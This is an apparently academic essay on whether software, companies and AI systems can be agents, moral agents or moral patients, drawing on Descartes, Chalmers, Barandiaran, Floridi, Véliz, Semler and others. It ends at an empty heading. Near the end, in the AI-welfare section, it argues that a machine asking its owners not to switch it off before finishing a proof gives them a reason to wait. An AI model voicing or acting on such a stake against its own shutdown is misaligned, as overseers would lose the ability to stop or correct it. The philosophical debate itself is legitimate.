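Suppose a program booking a customer's ticket is 90% sure which destination she means. If a wrong ticket costs $300 and the trouble of answering a question costs her the equivalent of $1, guessing has an expected cost of $30, so the program should ask. It should guess only if it is more than about 99.7% sure. To apply this rule, it needs information about the customer and a rough idea of what matters to her, but it doesn't need to feel anything about booking the wrong destination.

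A human travel agent would probably ask too. If the customer didn't answer and the flights were filling up, the agent would have to guess. She might remember that the customer's sister in Maine had just had a baby, and suspect that the trip had nothing to do with the meeting. The program could draw the same conclusion if it had the information and recognised that it mattered.

| | Vending machine | Flight-booking program | Human travel agent |
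|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | from the bus company | from the customer, who approves the purchase | from the customer, as far as the agent reasonably believes |
| Task | print a ticket | find, book and pay for a flight | find, book and pay for a flight |
| Discretion | none | which flight to propose, and whether to ask | the same, with a wider range of considerations |
| Who bears the cost of a wrong ticket | usually the customer | the customer, unless she has a claim against the supplier | the customer, or the agent if she was careless |

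The program and the travel agent differ most when they make a mistake. If the travel agent reasonably believed that the customer meant Oregon, she acted within her authority, and the customer has to pay for the ticket. If she carelessly ignored an email that mentioned Maine, she breached her duty of care, and the customer can claim the money from her. If the program ignored the same email, the customer would have to claim against the company that supplies the program. Desai and Riedl expect such companies to disclaim perfect operation in their terms of service, and this company could also argue that the customer had approved the booking.

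## Whether an agent needs a body

An agent needs some way of affecting things outside itself, or it can only think. People use their bodies for this. Software and companies have other means, so whether they can be agents depends on which feature of a body matters. A functional definition requires neither limbs nor a metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues' general account of agency, which bacteria satisfy, also requires an agent to keep itself in existence, which today's language models don't do.

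### Elisabeth's question to Descartes

In May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how the soul, if it is only a thinking substance, can move the body in voluntary action. She thought that how a thing moves depends on how hard and in what manner it is pushed, and on the shape and surface of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and having a shape requires taking up space. The soul as Descartes described it takes up no space, so it seemed to her that it couldn't touch anything.

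In *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (Descartes, 2017), Descartes replied to Elisabeth that people go wrong when they picture the soul moving the body as one body moves another, and that they have a separate, basic notion of the union of soul and body. He compared this to an old theory in which weight is distinct from the stone and drives it downwards without touching it. People had no trouble imagining that. Elisabeth answered that Descartes considered the theory false, so she didn't see how it could help. She found it easier to believe that the soul is material. She also wondered why a soul that can exist without a body should lose its ability to reason because of some vapour in the body.

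Descartes then admitted that the mind can't clearly conceive of soul and body as both two things and one thing at the same time. He recommended ordinary life and conversation rather than metaphysics for understanding their union. This doesn't answer Elisabeth's question. Her physics was too narrow, since a magnet moves a nail without touching it, but a magnet's position and strength determine what it moves and how far. The soul as Descartes conceives it has neither, so he can't explain why a woman's decision to raise an arm raises her own arm and not her neighbour's.

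### Avicenna's flying man and thinkers without senses

In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air. He can't see anything, he feels no breeze, and his limbs don't touch each other. Avicenna was sure that the man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs. Many readers think that Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body, as Descartes did six centuries later.

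Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, uses the flying man to ask whether something could think without ever having been able to sense. The flying man is an imperfect example, because he has working eyes and may feel the position of his limbs. Chalmers therefore defines a "pure thinker" as a being that thinks but has never had any senses, including bodily ones, and has no mental imagery. Chalmers knows of no human case, but he finds it easy to conceive of an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and later proves that there are infinitely many primes.

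Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. One reason would be a discovery that all thinking depends on some hidden process that requires senses, much as chemists discovered that all water contains hydrogen. Another would be proof that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for the concept *red* but much less so for *two*. Chalmers finds no convincing reason of either kind. His argument depends on trusting what people can conceive, so it makes pure thinkers plausible but doesn't prove they are possible.

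A pure thinker has no outputs, so it couldn't book a flight or move a stone. It might still act in its own mind, by trying one proof and then switching to another. In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis on embodiment and agency, Miller (2025) doesn't count such a being as a full agent, because it can't compare what it expected with what happened. Predicting the result of a sum, for example, is the same as doing the sum. But people catch mistakes in mental arithmetic, for instance by adding the numbers again in a different order. If pure thinkers are possible, some could probably be agents in this limited way.

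Chalmers points out that language models aren't pure thinkers, because they have inputs and outputs. A model can therefore affect the world if something outside it responds to the text it produces.

### Four meanings of "embodied"

People who say that an agent must be embodied can mean at least four things:

- It is made of matter.
- It has a body that it can move.
- It has a living body, which will break down unless the organism maintains it.
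- It keeps track of how its outputs change its inputs.

Software always runs on physical chips, but so does a pocket calculator, so people who say that software lacks a body must mean something other than a lack of hardware. Miller says that nobody calls GPT-4 embodied just because it has cables and motherboards, and compares a body that doesn't affect the thinker's experience to googly eyes stuck on a server.

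The brain keeps track of its outputs by sending copies of its motor commands to the sensory systems. When a woman turns her head, the copy lets her expect the feeling of her hair moving against her neck, so she doesn't think somebody has touched her. According to Miller, such copies would have helped early animals ignore changes they had caused and attend to the rustle of a predator.

A flight-booking program can do something similar without moving anything. Suppose an airline's website shows $s$ free seats and the program books $a$ of them. It should predict that the website will now show

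$$\hat{s} = s - a$$

If there were nine seats and the program booked one, it should predict that eight will be left. If the website shows seven, the program can attribute one missing seat to its own purchase and the other to another customer. If the website still shows nine, the booking may have failed.

| | Made of matter | Can move its body | Has a living body to maintain | Tracks how its outputs change its inputs |
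|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Person with total paralysis | yes | no | yes | only with a device that reads brain signals |
| *E. coli* | yes | yes | yes | hardly, since it can't tell its own effects from other changes |
| Warehouse robot | yes | yes | no | usually |
| Flight-booking program | yes | no | no | yes, if it checks results against predictions |

An engineer could give the program a movable body by connecting it to a robot, but software doesn't have one of its own.

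Miller argues that agents must at least have a sense of being embodied. Miller starts from the claim that an intentional act is a bodily movement with an expected result, which assumes that agents have bodies. Miller then makes the requirement easier to meet by denying that a body's parts must be joined. A device that senses conditions in a house and directly controls its lights would count as embodied, even though the lights are on the ceiling. But if a body can include anything a system senses with or controls directly, it is hard to see why the booking program's connection to the airline's computers shouldn't count too.

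### Brooks's robots and Etzioni's softbots

Computer scientists had a similar dispute in the early 1990s. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) based his approach to AI on embodiment and situatedness, which means that a machine deals directly with the world around it. His group at MIT built complete robots out of networks of simple elements that closely connected sensing to action. Earlier robots had kept body and computer apart. The paper gives the example of Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s that had an off-board computer and worked in a mostly static environment.

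Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, answered that researchers could study complete agents in software. He called these agents "softbots", short for software robots. He considered operating systems and databases real environments, and the paper's abstract describes robotics as "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. Softbots cost less to build and test than robots. They also let researchers work on problems such as planning with incomplete information, instead of difficult problems of perception and movement that Etzioni considered peripheral.

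A year later, Etzioni had a working example that used the internet. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) lists the softbot's "effectors", which included email, commands for changing files, and ftp, a system for transferring files between computers. Its "sensors" included archie and gopher, which people used to find things online before modern search engines.

Etzioni and Brooks disagreed about how to do AI research, not about the definition of an agent, but the softbot is still a good example of acting without a movable body. It changes something when it deletes a file, just as a robot does when it pushes a box off a table. A defender of Brooks could object that the softbot's environment is too easy, because the exact result of a command is usually available to a program, whereas a robot's wheels slip and its cameras get dirty. That is a good reason to think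 that softbots won't learn to cope with slipping wheels, but they can still act in an easy environment, just as a chess player's moves are her own actions even though chess has exact rules.

### Companies and borrowed bodies

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit treat companies as agents, although the bodies and brains in a company belong to its members. One reason for doing so is that a company can reach a judgement that most of its members don't share. Suppose the three directors of an airline agree that it should open a route if, and only if, there is enough demand and a landing slot is available. They vote as follows:

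| | Enough demand? | Slot available? | Open the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the airline adopted the majority view in every column, it would contradict itself. It therefore needs a procedure, such as voting only on demand and slots and then drawing the conclusion from those votes. This procedure leads the airline to open the route, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The decision depends on the directors' votes, but calling it the majority's view would be misleading.

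A company still can't act unless a person does something for it, such as signing a contract or flying a plane. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls it a "proxy action" when, for example, a spokesperson makes a statement on behalf of a president. Miller argues that such an action still begins with a bodily movement, because the president had to consent. This argument works for presidents, but a company has no body, so its directors have to consent for it too.

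Companies are therefore good evidence that an agent doesn't need a body of its own. But a company whose members all died would do nothing, so companies don't give much reason to think agents could exist without any bodies. They also don't show that agency is possible without brains. Software is a better test of that, because the booking program can choose and buy a ticket while everybody at the company that runs it is asleep.

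### Language models and self-maintenance

The best argument that agents need living bodies comes from Barandiaran, one of the three philosophers who proposed individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry as conditions for agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, and conclude that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and only partly meet the asymmetry condition.

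Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and to distinguish itself from its surroundings by doing so. A language model depends on people and machines to exist, and running it doesn't change it. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say whether the system is the text being processed, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about.

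Normativity requires that things can go well or badly for the system itself. A bacterium that finds no food will die, but nothing comparable happens to a language model that answers badly. Its standards come from its training, which adjusts the model to reduce a measure of error that people chose. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model doesn't detect its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look for them. This is their weakest evidence, because they also report that developers now often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. They could still say that the developers supplied the standard such a model uses to correct itself.

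Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of what it does. A bare model produces text only when prompted. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and developers can add memory, planning and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model with these additions can depend less on the prompt.

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models have a body in some sense. They count the training texts as a kind of body ("corpus" is Latin for "body"), and the models also depend on computers, energy and the people who label data. But the models lack sensors and limbs, and adding images doesn't make up for this, because a model that analyses a photograph doesn't explore a scene by moving and seeing what changes. The criticism applies less well to a program that clicks a button and then examines the new page, though Barandiaran and Almendros would add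 that the program has no goal of its own in doing so.

Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and deny that it is an autonomous agent. They accept that language models with suitable additions might already count as "autonomous agents" if the term means only systems that carry out long tasks automatically. At the 2026 symposium that Facal summarises, Barandiaran described current AI as a form of intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had called it "agency without intelligence". Floridi's sense of agency requires only that a system can do things without outside control, so the two can disagree about the word "agency" while agreeing about how the software works.

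### The functionalist reply

Functionalists can accept that organisms maintain themselves but deny that this makes their behaviour action. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the position fairly before rejecting it. A man takes an umbrella because he has read that it will rain and knows that umbrellas keep people dry. On this view, his behaviour is action because he draws the right conclusion from what he represents about the world. A language model that receives the forecast as text is in much the same position as a man who reads it on his phone. It can't carry an umbrella, but it can tell somebody to take one or send a signal that closes a car window.

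Barandiaran and Almendros consider the functionalist view too liberal because not every output is an action. They contrast reaching for a bike with being pushed towards it by the wind. But functionalists can explain the difference too. If the bike were a metre to the left, someone reaching for it would reach further left, whereas the wind would push them the same way as before.

People also do many things that don't keep them alive, as when a dying man changes his will. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that people maintain identities as well as bodies, and that the dying man may be acting as a father. But as with the smoker's habit, this answer makes a living body less important, since software might one day have self-sustaining habits too.

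Suppose a booking program has to earn commissions to pay for its server, and its operator will delete it if the money runs out, so it now has something to lose. Barandiaran could object that the program still doesn't produce or repair itself, and that the threat comes from a rule its operator could drop at any time. Functionalists could point out that the program searches for flights and buys tickets exactly as it did before the rule. They are right that the rule doesn't affect whether the program is acting when it buys a ticket. But Barandiaran's objection is a good reason to doubt that anything is good or bad *for the program* in the way that food is good for a bacterium.

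One can also apply his conditions less strictly. Clémence Bergerot, who spoke at the same symposium, used similar criteria to assess reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Facal reports that she found rudimentary forms of all three, limited because designers choose the program's boundaries and goals. She therefore prefers to speak of degrees of agency. The participants did not agree on whether agency depends on function alone or also on a material body.

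### The Cartesian cut

Many current AI agents consist of a language model and separate software that turns the model's text into actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between them the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's division between mind and body. If the flight-booking program has this design, it works roughly as follows:

1. The control software, or "runtime", combines the customer's request with a description of the available tools and any earlier results.
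2. The model reads this text and writes a plan and a command, such as a search for flights on Friday.
3. The runtime checks that the program has permission to use the tool, and then runs the search.
4. The runtime adds the results to the text and returns it to the model, until it reaches a condition for stopping.

Elisabeth's question has an ordinary answer for this program. The model's text moves money because the runtime detects a payment command in it and sends the command to the bank.

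According to the paper, brains evolved to control behaviour, and they make predictions because this improves control. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body upright and breathing, and dense connections link them to other circuits that choose between competing actions. Developers of language-model agents instead train a model to predict text first and add control afterwards. Any information the model needs about permissions, memory or failed attempts has to reach it as text.

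This design lets developers record every command, restrict the tools and change the rules without retraining the model. But a small change in how the runtime words or stores information can noticeably change the whole program's behavior. The paper compares the design with two alternatives. In "bounded services", people keep the power to act and use the model for advice or checking. In "integrated agents", the system learns for itself when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors.

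The paper says that the term "Cartesian" is "not a claim about minds or metaphysics", though the name can suggest that the model is a mind and the runtime its body. Both are software on physical computers, and the boundary between them does not show whether either one thinks.

The cut between model and runtime makes it harder to say which thing is the agent. The model is one candidate, because it selects the flight and developers can connect it to a different runtime, much as a carpenter can change tools. But in a program with a strong cut, the runtime also stores the model's memory and controls when it stops, which a carpenter's tools don't do for her. Without the runtime, the model could write "buy the 9:40 flight" but couldn't buy the ticket. The runtime alone is a worse candidate, because it has permission to spend money but can't work out which flight the customer would want.

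The whole program is therefore the best candidate for the agent under a functional definition. It takes in the request, selects a flight, buys it and adjusts if the purchase fails, and neither the model nor the harness does all of this alone. GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games support this view, because its score depended so heavily on the harness that the score reflects the performance of both together.

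The answer could change as developers train models on the results of their own actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how this training can move decisions about retrying, remembering and stopping from the runtime into the model. If nearly all of them moved, the runtime would be more like a carpenter's tools, and it would make more sense to call the model the agent. For now, the runtime still makes some of these decisions. Suppose a booking program's runtime gets no reply from a bank and automatically resends the payment, so the customer pays for two tickets. The program as a whole bought two, since the model requested only one ticket and the runtime had no information about how many the customer wanted.

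## Cognition as a condition for being a moral agent or a moral patient

A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does, while a moral patient is something that others can wrong. Something can be an agent in the functional sense without being either. If a booking program buys two tickets instead of one, the customer will want her money back, but she won't think that the program is guilty or that she would wrong it by deleting it. On most accounts, a moral agent needs a good deal of cognition, including concepts and reasoning, but a moral patient may need very little if the capacity to suffer is enough. Philosophers disagree about whether either must be conscious.

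### Locke's persons, Kant's rational beings and Bentham's question

John Locke, in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), distinguished being human from being a person. A human being is a living animal of a certain kind, while a person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times. Locke called "person" a forensic term because people use it to assign actions and what those actions deserve. On his view, someone who can't be conscious of having done something is not the person who did it. He acknowledged that courts punish people for what they did while drunk, even if they remember nothing, but said this is because courts can't tell real forgetting from pretence. He expected that God would be able to tell the difference.

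Immanuel Kant thought that moral agents and moral patients are the same beings, because he based both statuses on reason. According to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a rational being can act on principles that it recognises, which makes it responsible for what it does. The same capacity gives it dignity, so others must never treat it merely as a means. Kant called beings without reason "things". In his lectures on ethics, he discussed a man who has his old dog shot because it can no longer work for him. Kant thought the man didn't wrong the dog, since a dog can't judge, but did damage his own kindness, which he owed to other people.

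Jeremy Bentham asked of animals, "Can they suffer?" in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He thought it didn't matter whether they could reason or talk, and he pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. But Bentham was asking who can be wronged, not who can be held responsible, so one can accept both Kant's account of moral agents and Bentham's account of moral patients.

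### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Bentham's remark about babies points to a serious problem for anyone who bases moral patiency on reason. These three claims can't all be true:

1. Only rational beings are moral patients.
2. A newborn baby is not a rational being.
3. A newborn baby is a moral patient.

Hardly anyone will give up the third claim. Some defenders of the first say that a baby counts because it will become rational. But the potential to become something doesn't usually bring the rights that come with being it. A medical student, for example, can't yet write prescriptions. And some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to reason about principles, yet we can plainly wrong them.

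Another defence is that human beings are rational by nature, even if illness or injury prevents a particular person from reasoning. This covers every human being, but it makes one being's status depend on what others of its kind can do. If a chimpanzee learned to discuss its future with its keepers, nobody would think it right to ignore what it said on the grounds that other chimpanzees can't talk.

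The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to looking for a psychological qualification for moral status. She bases moral status on relationships, such as being some mother's child. Her view is closer to how families think, but it doesn't explain why a man who kicks a stray dog wrongs it even if the dog has no relationship with anybody.

It is simpler to give up the first claim and accept that newborns are moral patients because they can feel pain. Whether cognition is then still a condition for being a moral patient depends on what "cognition" means. Descartes counted sensations as thoughts, so he would have called pain a kind of thinking. Pain also carries information, since it usually guides an animal away from injury. But on Bentham's view, pain matters morally because it hurts, and a being could feel pain without being able to reason.

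### Floridi and Sanders's "mind-less morality"

Babies show that a moral patient need not be a moral agent. They don't show what moral agency requires, and it might require less than Locke and Kant thought. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a "mind-less morality" in which a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. An agent must have three features:

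- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

If agents are defined as systems that are interactive, autonomous and adaptable, a moral agent is one whose actions can do good or evil. A simple thermostat is only interactive. A thermostat that runs on a clock and learns a household's habits could have all three features, and it might be a moral agent if it kept a frail man's flat warm.

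Whether something has these features depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of observable properties that someone uses to describe it. Suppose a customer describes her booking program only by what she types and which seats it proposes. For months it proposes window seats and she changes them to aisle seats, until it starts proposing aisle seats itself. At her level, the program has changed its rules. Its programmer might see one unchanging rule: "Propose the kind of seat she has chosen most often."

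Morality is then a threshold on what one observes. Let $v(a)$ be the money that a program charges without approval in action $a$, and let $\theta$ be the limit. An agent is

$$\text{good if } v(a) \le \theta \text{ for every } a, \qquad \text{evil if } v(a) > \theta \text{ for some } a$$

If the limit is zero, a program that handles a million purchases correctly and then charges one customer twice is evil. That use of the word is strange, but it makes more sense as a label for a system that somebody should repair or switch off. An engineer can trace the double charge to the program before anyone has settled who is to blame. Floridi and Sanders also distinguish being the source of a harm from being responsible for it, and they think responsibility requires the right intentional states.

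*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues in reply that we should use the designer's level. On this view, if the designer can see that a program runs on a table of rules it can't modify, the program isn't a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility. The designer's level is better for finding out what the designer controlled. But a program can't be ruled out as a moral agent just because its rules never change at some level, since humans are moral agents and their brains obey unchanging physical laws.

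A more serious problem is that the definition ignores what an agent knows and why it acts. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals can be moral agents, so a search dog that finds survivors in a collapsed building could be a good moral agent. Its handler may have gone in knowing the danger, because lives were at stake, but the definition doesn't distinguish the handler from the dog on that basis. Moral agency under this definition also usually involves cognition, because a system that adapts usually does so by storing something about its past, which is cognition in the broad sense. A system whose rules changed at random might qualify without it.

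### Himma and Johnson on mental causes

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from a narrower idea of agency. Agents are intentional beings that perform acts, so a dog is an agent but a tree growing leaves is not. A moral agent must also choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic principles such as the one against harming people, recognizing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases.

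None of these conditions mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks they presuppose it. Moral agents are accountable, and he considers it irrational to praise or punish anything that can't feel states like pride and shame. This isn't fully convincing. A woman who dies rescuing a stranger deserves praise she will never feel, and it isn't irrational to praise her at her funeral. Courts also have reasons to fine a company whether or not it can feel ashamed, such as getting it to stop polluting a river.

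*Do others mind?* objects more generally to accounts like this one, arguing that internal mental states shouldn't be a condition of moral agency because of the problem of how anyone can know that others have minds. But the difficulty of checking a condition doesn't show that it isn't one, and people judge each other's intentions every day on ordinary evidence, as courts do.

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson also holds that moral agency needs mental causes. She relies on much the same conditions as the standard theory of action, but adds that the behaviour must help or harm a moral patient. Computers can meet this added condition, since a signal from one can turn off a life-support machine. But Johnson says that they have no mental states, and in particular no "intending to act". To explain what an intending adds, she imagines that John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do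 something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both have a gun within reach. Only John shoots. Johnson says the difference is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom, and she admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious.

Some programs are non-deterministic, so two copies of the same program could also behave differently in the same situation. Johnson replies that we can't know whether such programs are free in the way people are. If so, we should be agnostic about whether they are free, but she concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. Many philosophers also believe that people can be free even if their choices are fully determined, and on that view freedom needn't be a mystery that only humans share.

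Johnson's positive proposal is more persuasive. She calls computers "moral entities" because people build purposes into them. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies. Neither the designer nor the soldier who buried the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded, so it would be wrong to treat the death like one caused by a falling rock. Johnson says the same about a program that breaks into computers and learns better methods as it goes. If its makers cannot predict what it will do, they have knowingly taken a risk. In her later work with Powers on surrogate agency, she was more willing to compare computers with moral agents.

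### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a philosophical zombie wouldn't be a moral agent. Such a zombie has no experiences, but it behaves exactly like a person and would pass every test of moral conduct. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel no joy or guilt. She thinks existing algorithms resemble zombies in some of what they do, such as choosing which applicants a company hires.

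Véliz argues that moral agents must be autonomous and accountable. By autonomy she means the ability to govern oneself and respond to reasons. She considers eight meanings of the word and finds most of them irrelevant, including operating without human help, which tornadoes also do. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the woman's struggle is only an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and doesn't care. She thinks accountability also requires some sense of what it is like to be harmed. The agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

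Some of her examples show only that algorithms have limited abilities. She describes software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software can't question whether this is right or resign, but a zombie could, because it behaves as a person would. Her case against the zombie therefore depends on the claim that nobody who has never felt something like pain can understand why it is wrong to hurt someone.

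People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare genetic condition, are close to a test case for this claim. They never feel physical pain and have to learn from others what injuries are like, but there is no reason to think they can't understand why burning somebody is wrong. Véliz could answer that they have felt fear and grief, and that they understand pain by extending what they know from those feelings. So the condition shows that a person can understand a kind of suffering without having felt it, but it leaves open whether someone who had never suffered in any way could do so.

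Véliz also argues on practical grounds that blaming algorithms may let those who designed and deployed them escape blame, and that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that no algorithm could be a moral agent. Blaming one party also needn't excuse another, since a hospital and a surgeon can both be responsible for the same botched operation.

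### Semler's four capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent but can't give it phenomenal consciousness. She asks whether the robot would lack anything that moral agency requires. She accepts that it must have access consciousness, meaning that its information is available for reasoning and memory, but argues that it could have each of the four capacities she examines without feeling anything.

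The first capacity Semler discusses is action, and she accepts that a moral agent has to act intentionally and so needs beliefs, desires and intentions. But these often come without any feeling. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich is using her belief that Switzerland is a country, and there is nothing it is like to believe that. The woman can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

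One could object that these examples all involve conscious people. The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious, and the robot's states never could. The leading theories of belief support Semler better than these examples do. They define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, none of which requires a feeling.

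A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. Semler takes having a concept to mean, roughly, being able to use it as accurately and with as much sophistication as people do. The hardest case is the concept of pain. She grants that the robot would not know what pain feels like, but it could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know what it ought to do.

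Against this, Raffaele Rodogno compares someone without moral emotions to a blind woman who has a device for identifying colours. He argues that she can say which things are red but can't grasp how colours affect people's moods, because the effect depends on how the colours look. Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why it does. Semler is surely right that blind people have the concept of red, since they talk about colours with sighted people and are rarely misunderstood.

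The third capacity, responding to moral reasons, has three parts. In Semler's example, a man called Aleks can get home by a quick path, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a slower one. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick path, and let this reason guide his choice. If the bystander moved away, Aleks would take the quick path. The robot could do all of this too. Véliz thinks that an agent must also feel motivated by a reason, but people sometimes work out what is right without feeling motivated to do it. Semler adds that fear and self-interest often motivate them to do the wrong thing.

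The last capacity is moral understanding. Someone might follow moral rules without knowing why they hold. Semler tests for this understanding with three reasoning abilities, borrowed from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give that explanation in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

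Critics think that understanding also requires empathy. Psychopaths are usually good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling, which suggests that sharing it is what matters. Semler answers that psychopaths might be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem might be poor self-control. She also points out that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they can't imagine being one. This example is weaker than she needs, because people who worry about octopuses already know from their own lives that suffering is bad. Semler acknowledges that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she thinks her opponents must now explain why a little experience of pain should make such a difference.

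A robot without feelings might understand unfairness about as well as people do and still miss something about torture. Someone who has been burned knows what is bad about being burned, whereas the robot knows only that people hate it and call it bad. This is a strong reason to doubt that the robot fully understands cruelty, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it understands what is wrong with a rigged election or a broken promise, which can be wrong even if nobody is ever upset by it.

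Véliz also agrees with David Hume that beliefs can't move anyone to act unless passions are involved. Semler can accept a version of this, because her robot has desires, which might include a desire for other people's well-being. But if passions have to be felt, the robot has none. Semler concedes that she won't persuade those who, like P. F. Strawson, see emotions such as resentment as central to responsibility.

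Her argument therefore implies that a moral agent doesn't need feelings but does need beliefs, concepts and the ability to reason about unfamiliar cases. This excludes bacteria, thermostats and AI systems as they were when she wrote. Semler (2025) argues in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, that those AI systems lacked mental states and so could not act intentionally, let alone morally.

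### Whether agency alone makes something a moral patient

If moral patients must be conscious, Semler's robot would have moral duties and nobody would have any duties to it. Some philosophers avoid this odd result by arguing that agency might be enough for moral status. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe consciousness and "robust agency" as two routes by which an AI system could become a moral patient. Robust agency involves pursuing goals through one's own beliefs, desires and intentions, and in stronger forms also reflecting on them. They think there is a realistic chance that robust agency is enough, and that AI companies should prepare for that possibility.

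Suppose a machine has spent ten years on a mathematical proof, has decided after reflection that the proof is worth finishing, and has asked its owners not to switch it off before then. If they switch it off early for no good reason, they thwart something it was trying to do, whether or not it could have felt frustrated. Kantians have a particular reason to take this seriously, because Kant based dignity on the rational will and not on feelings. If Wilcox is right that intentional action entails sentience, any such machine would have feelings, and basing moral patiency on agency would include the same beings as basing it on sentience.

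In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a bolder argument about language-model agents. They discuss characters in Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each character has a description of its goals and a written record of what it observes. A language model picks out the important entries in this record, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

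The argument then has three steps:

1. On most theories of desire, the character wanted to hold the party.
2. On one leading theory of wellbeing, it is good for someone to get what she wants.
3. So things can go well or badly for the character.

The first step has fairly wide support. It holds if desires are dispositions to act, because the character did what would tend to bring the party about. It also holds if having a desire means being easy to interpret as having it, since little besides the goal unifies all those conversations. But if wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, and the character can't feel pleasure, the step fails. One may also doubt that the desire was the character's own, since it was written as a sentence in a file, and the character would have hated parties if a researcher had replaced that sentence with "You hate parties."

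Those who believe that only sentience matters will object to the second step. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things before it can have any interests. A boy who kicks a stone along a road does not act against its interests, because nothing he does to it can affect its welfare. On this view, the party took place as the file specified, but that did not benefit the character. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves deny that plants have wellbeing, although growing is in a sense good for a plant. They think that wellbeing depends partly on one's mental life, and their opponents need only add that this mental life must be felt.

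But people don't feel everything that is bad for them. A man whose friends secretly despise him seems worse off, even if he never finds out. Semler mentions that Gwen Bradford uses such cases to challenge the view that a being must be conscious to have any welfare. If welfare can include things that nobody experiences, this requirement needs a justification. A possible answer is that consciousness gives a being a welfare, and that things it doesn't experience can then also be good or bad for it. This answer resembles the claim that a moral agent needs at least a little experience of pain, and it needs a similar explanation.

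David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have serious projects but never feel pleasure, pain or any other good or bad feeling. Most people would think it monstrous to kill one just to save time on the way to work. If that is right, suffering isn't the only thing that matters morally. But because Vulcans are conscious, the example gives much less support to the idea that a being without any experience can be wronged.

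The sentience view is the stronger one for now, mainly because it is obvious why pain is bad and hard to say why an unfelt setback is. But the view is too uncertain to settle how people should treat a machine that pleads to finish its proof. If its owners would lose almost nothing by letting it run, even a small chance that switching it off would wrong it is a reason to wait.

The table shows how far agents and patients can come apart. It assumes that zombies are possible.

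| | Moral agent for Semler | Moral patient if only sentience counts | Moral patient if robust agency also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | yes | yes | yes |
| Newborn baby | no | yes | yes |
| Philosophical zombie | yes | no | yes |
| Clever planner with no feelings or moral concepts | no | no | yes |
| Simple thermostat | no | no | no |

### How people attribute minds

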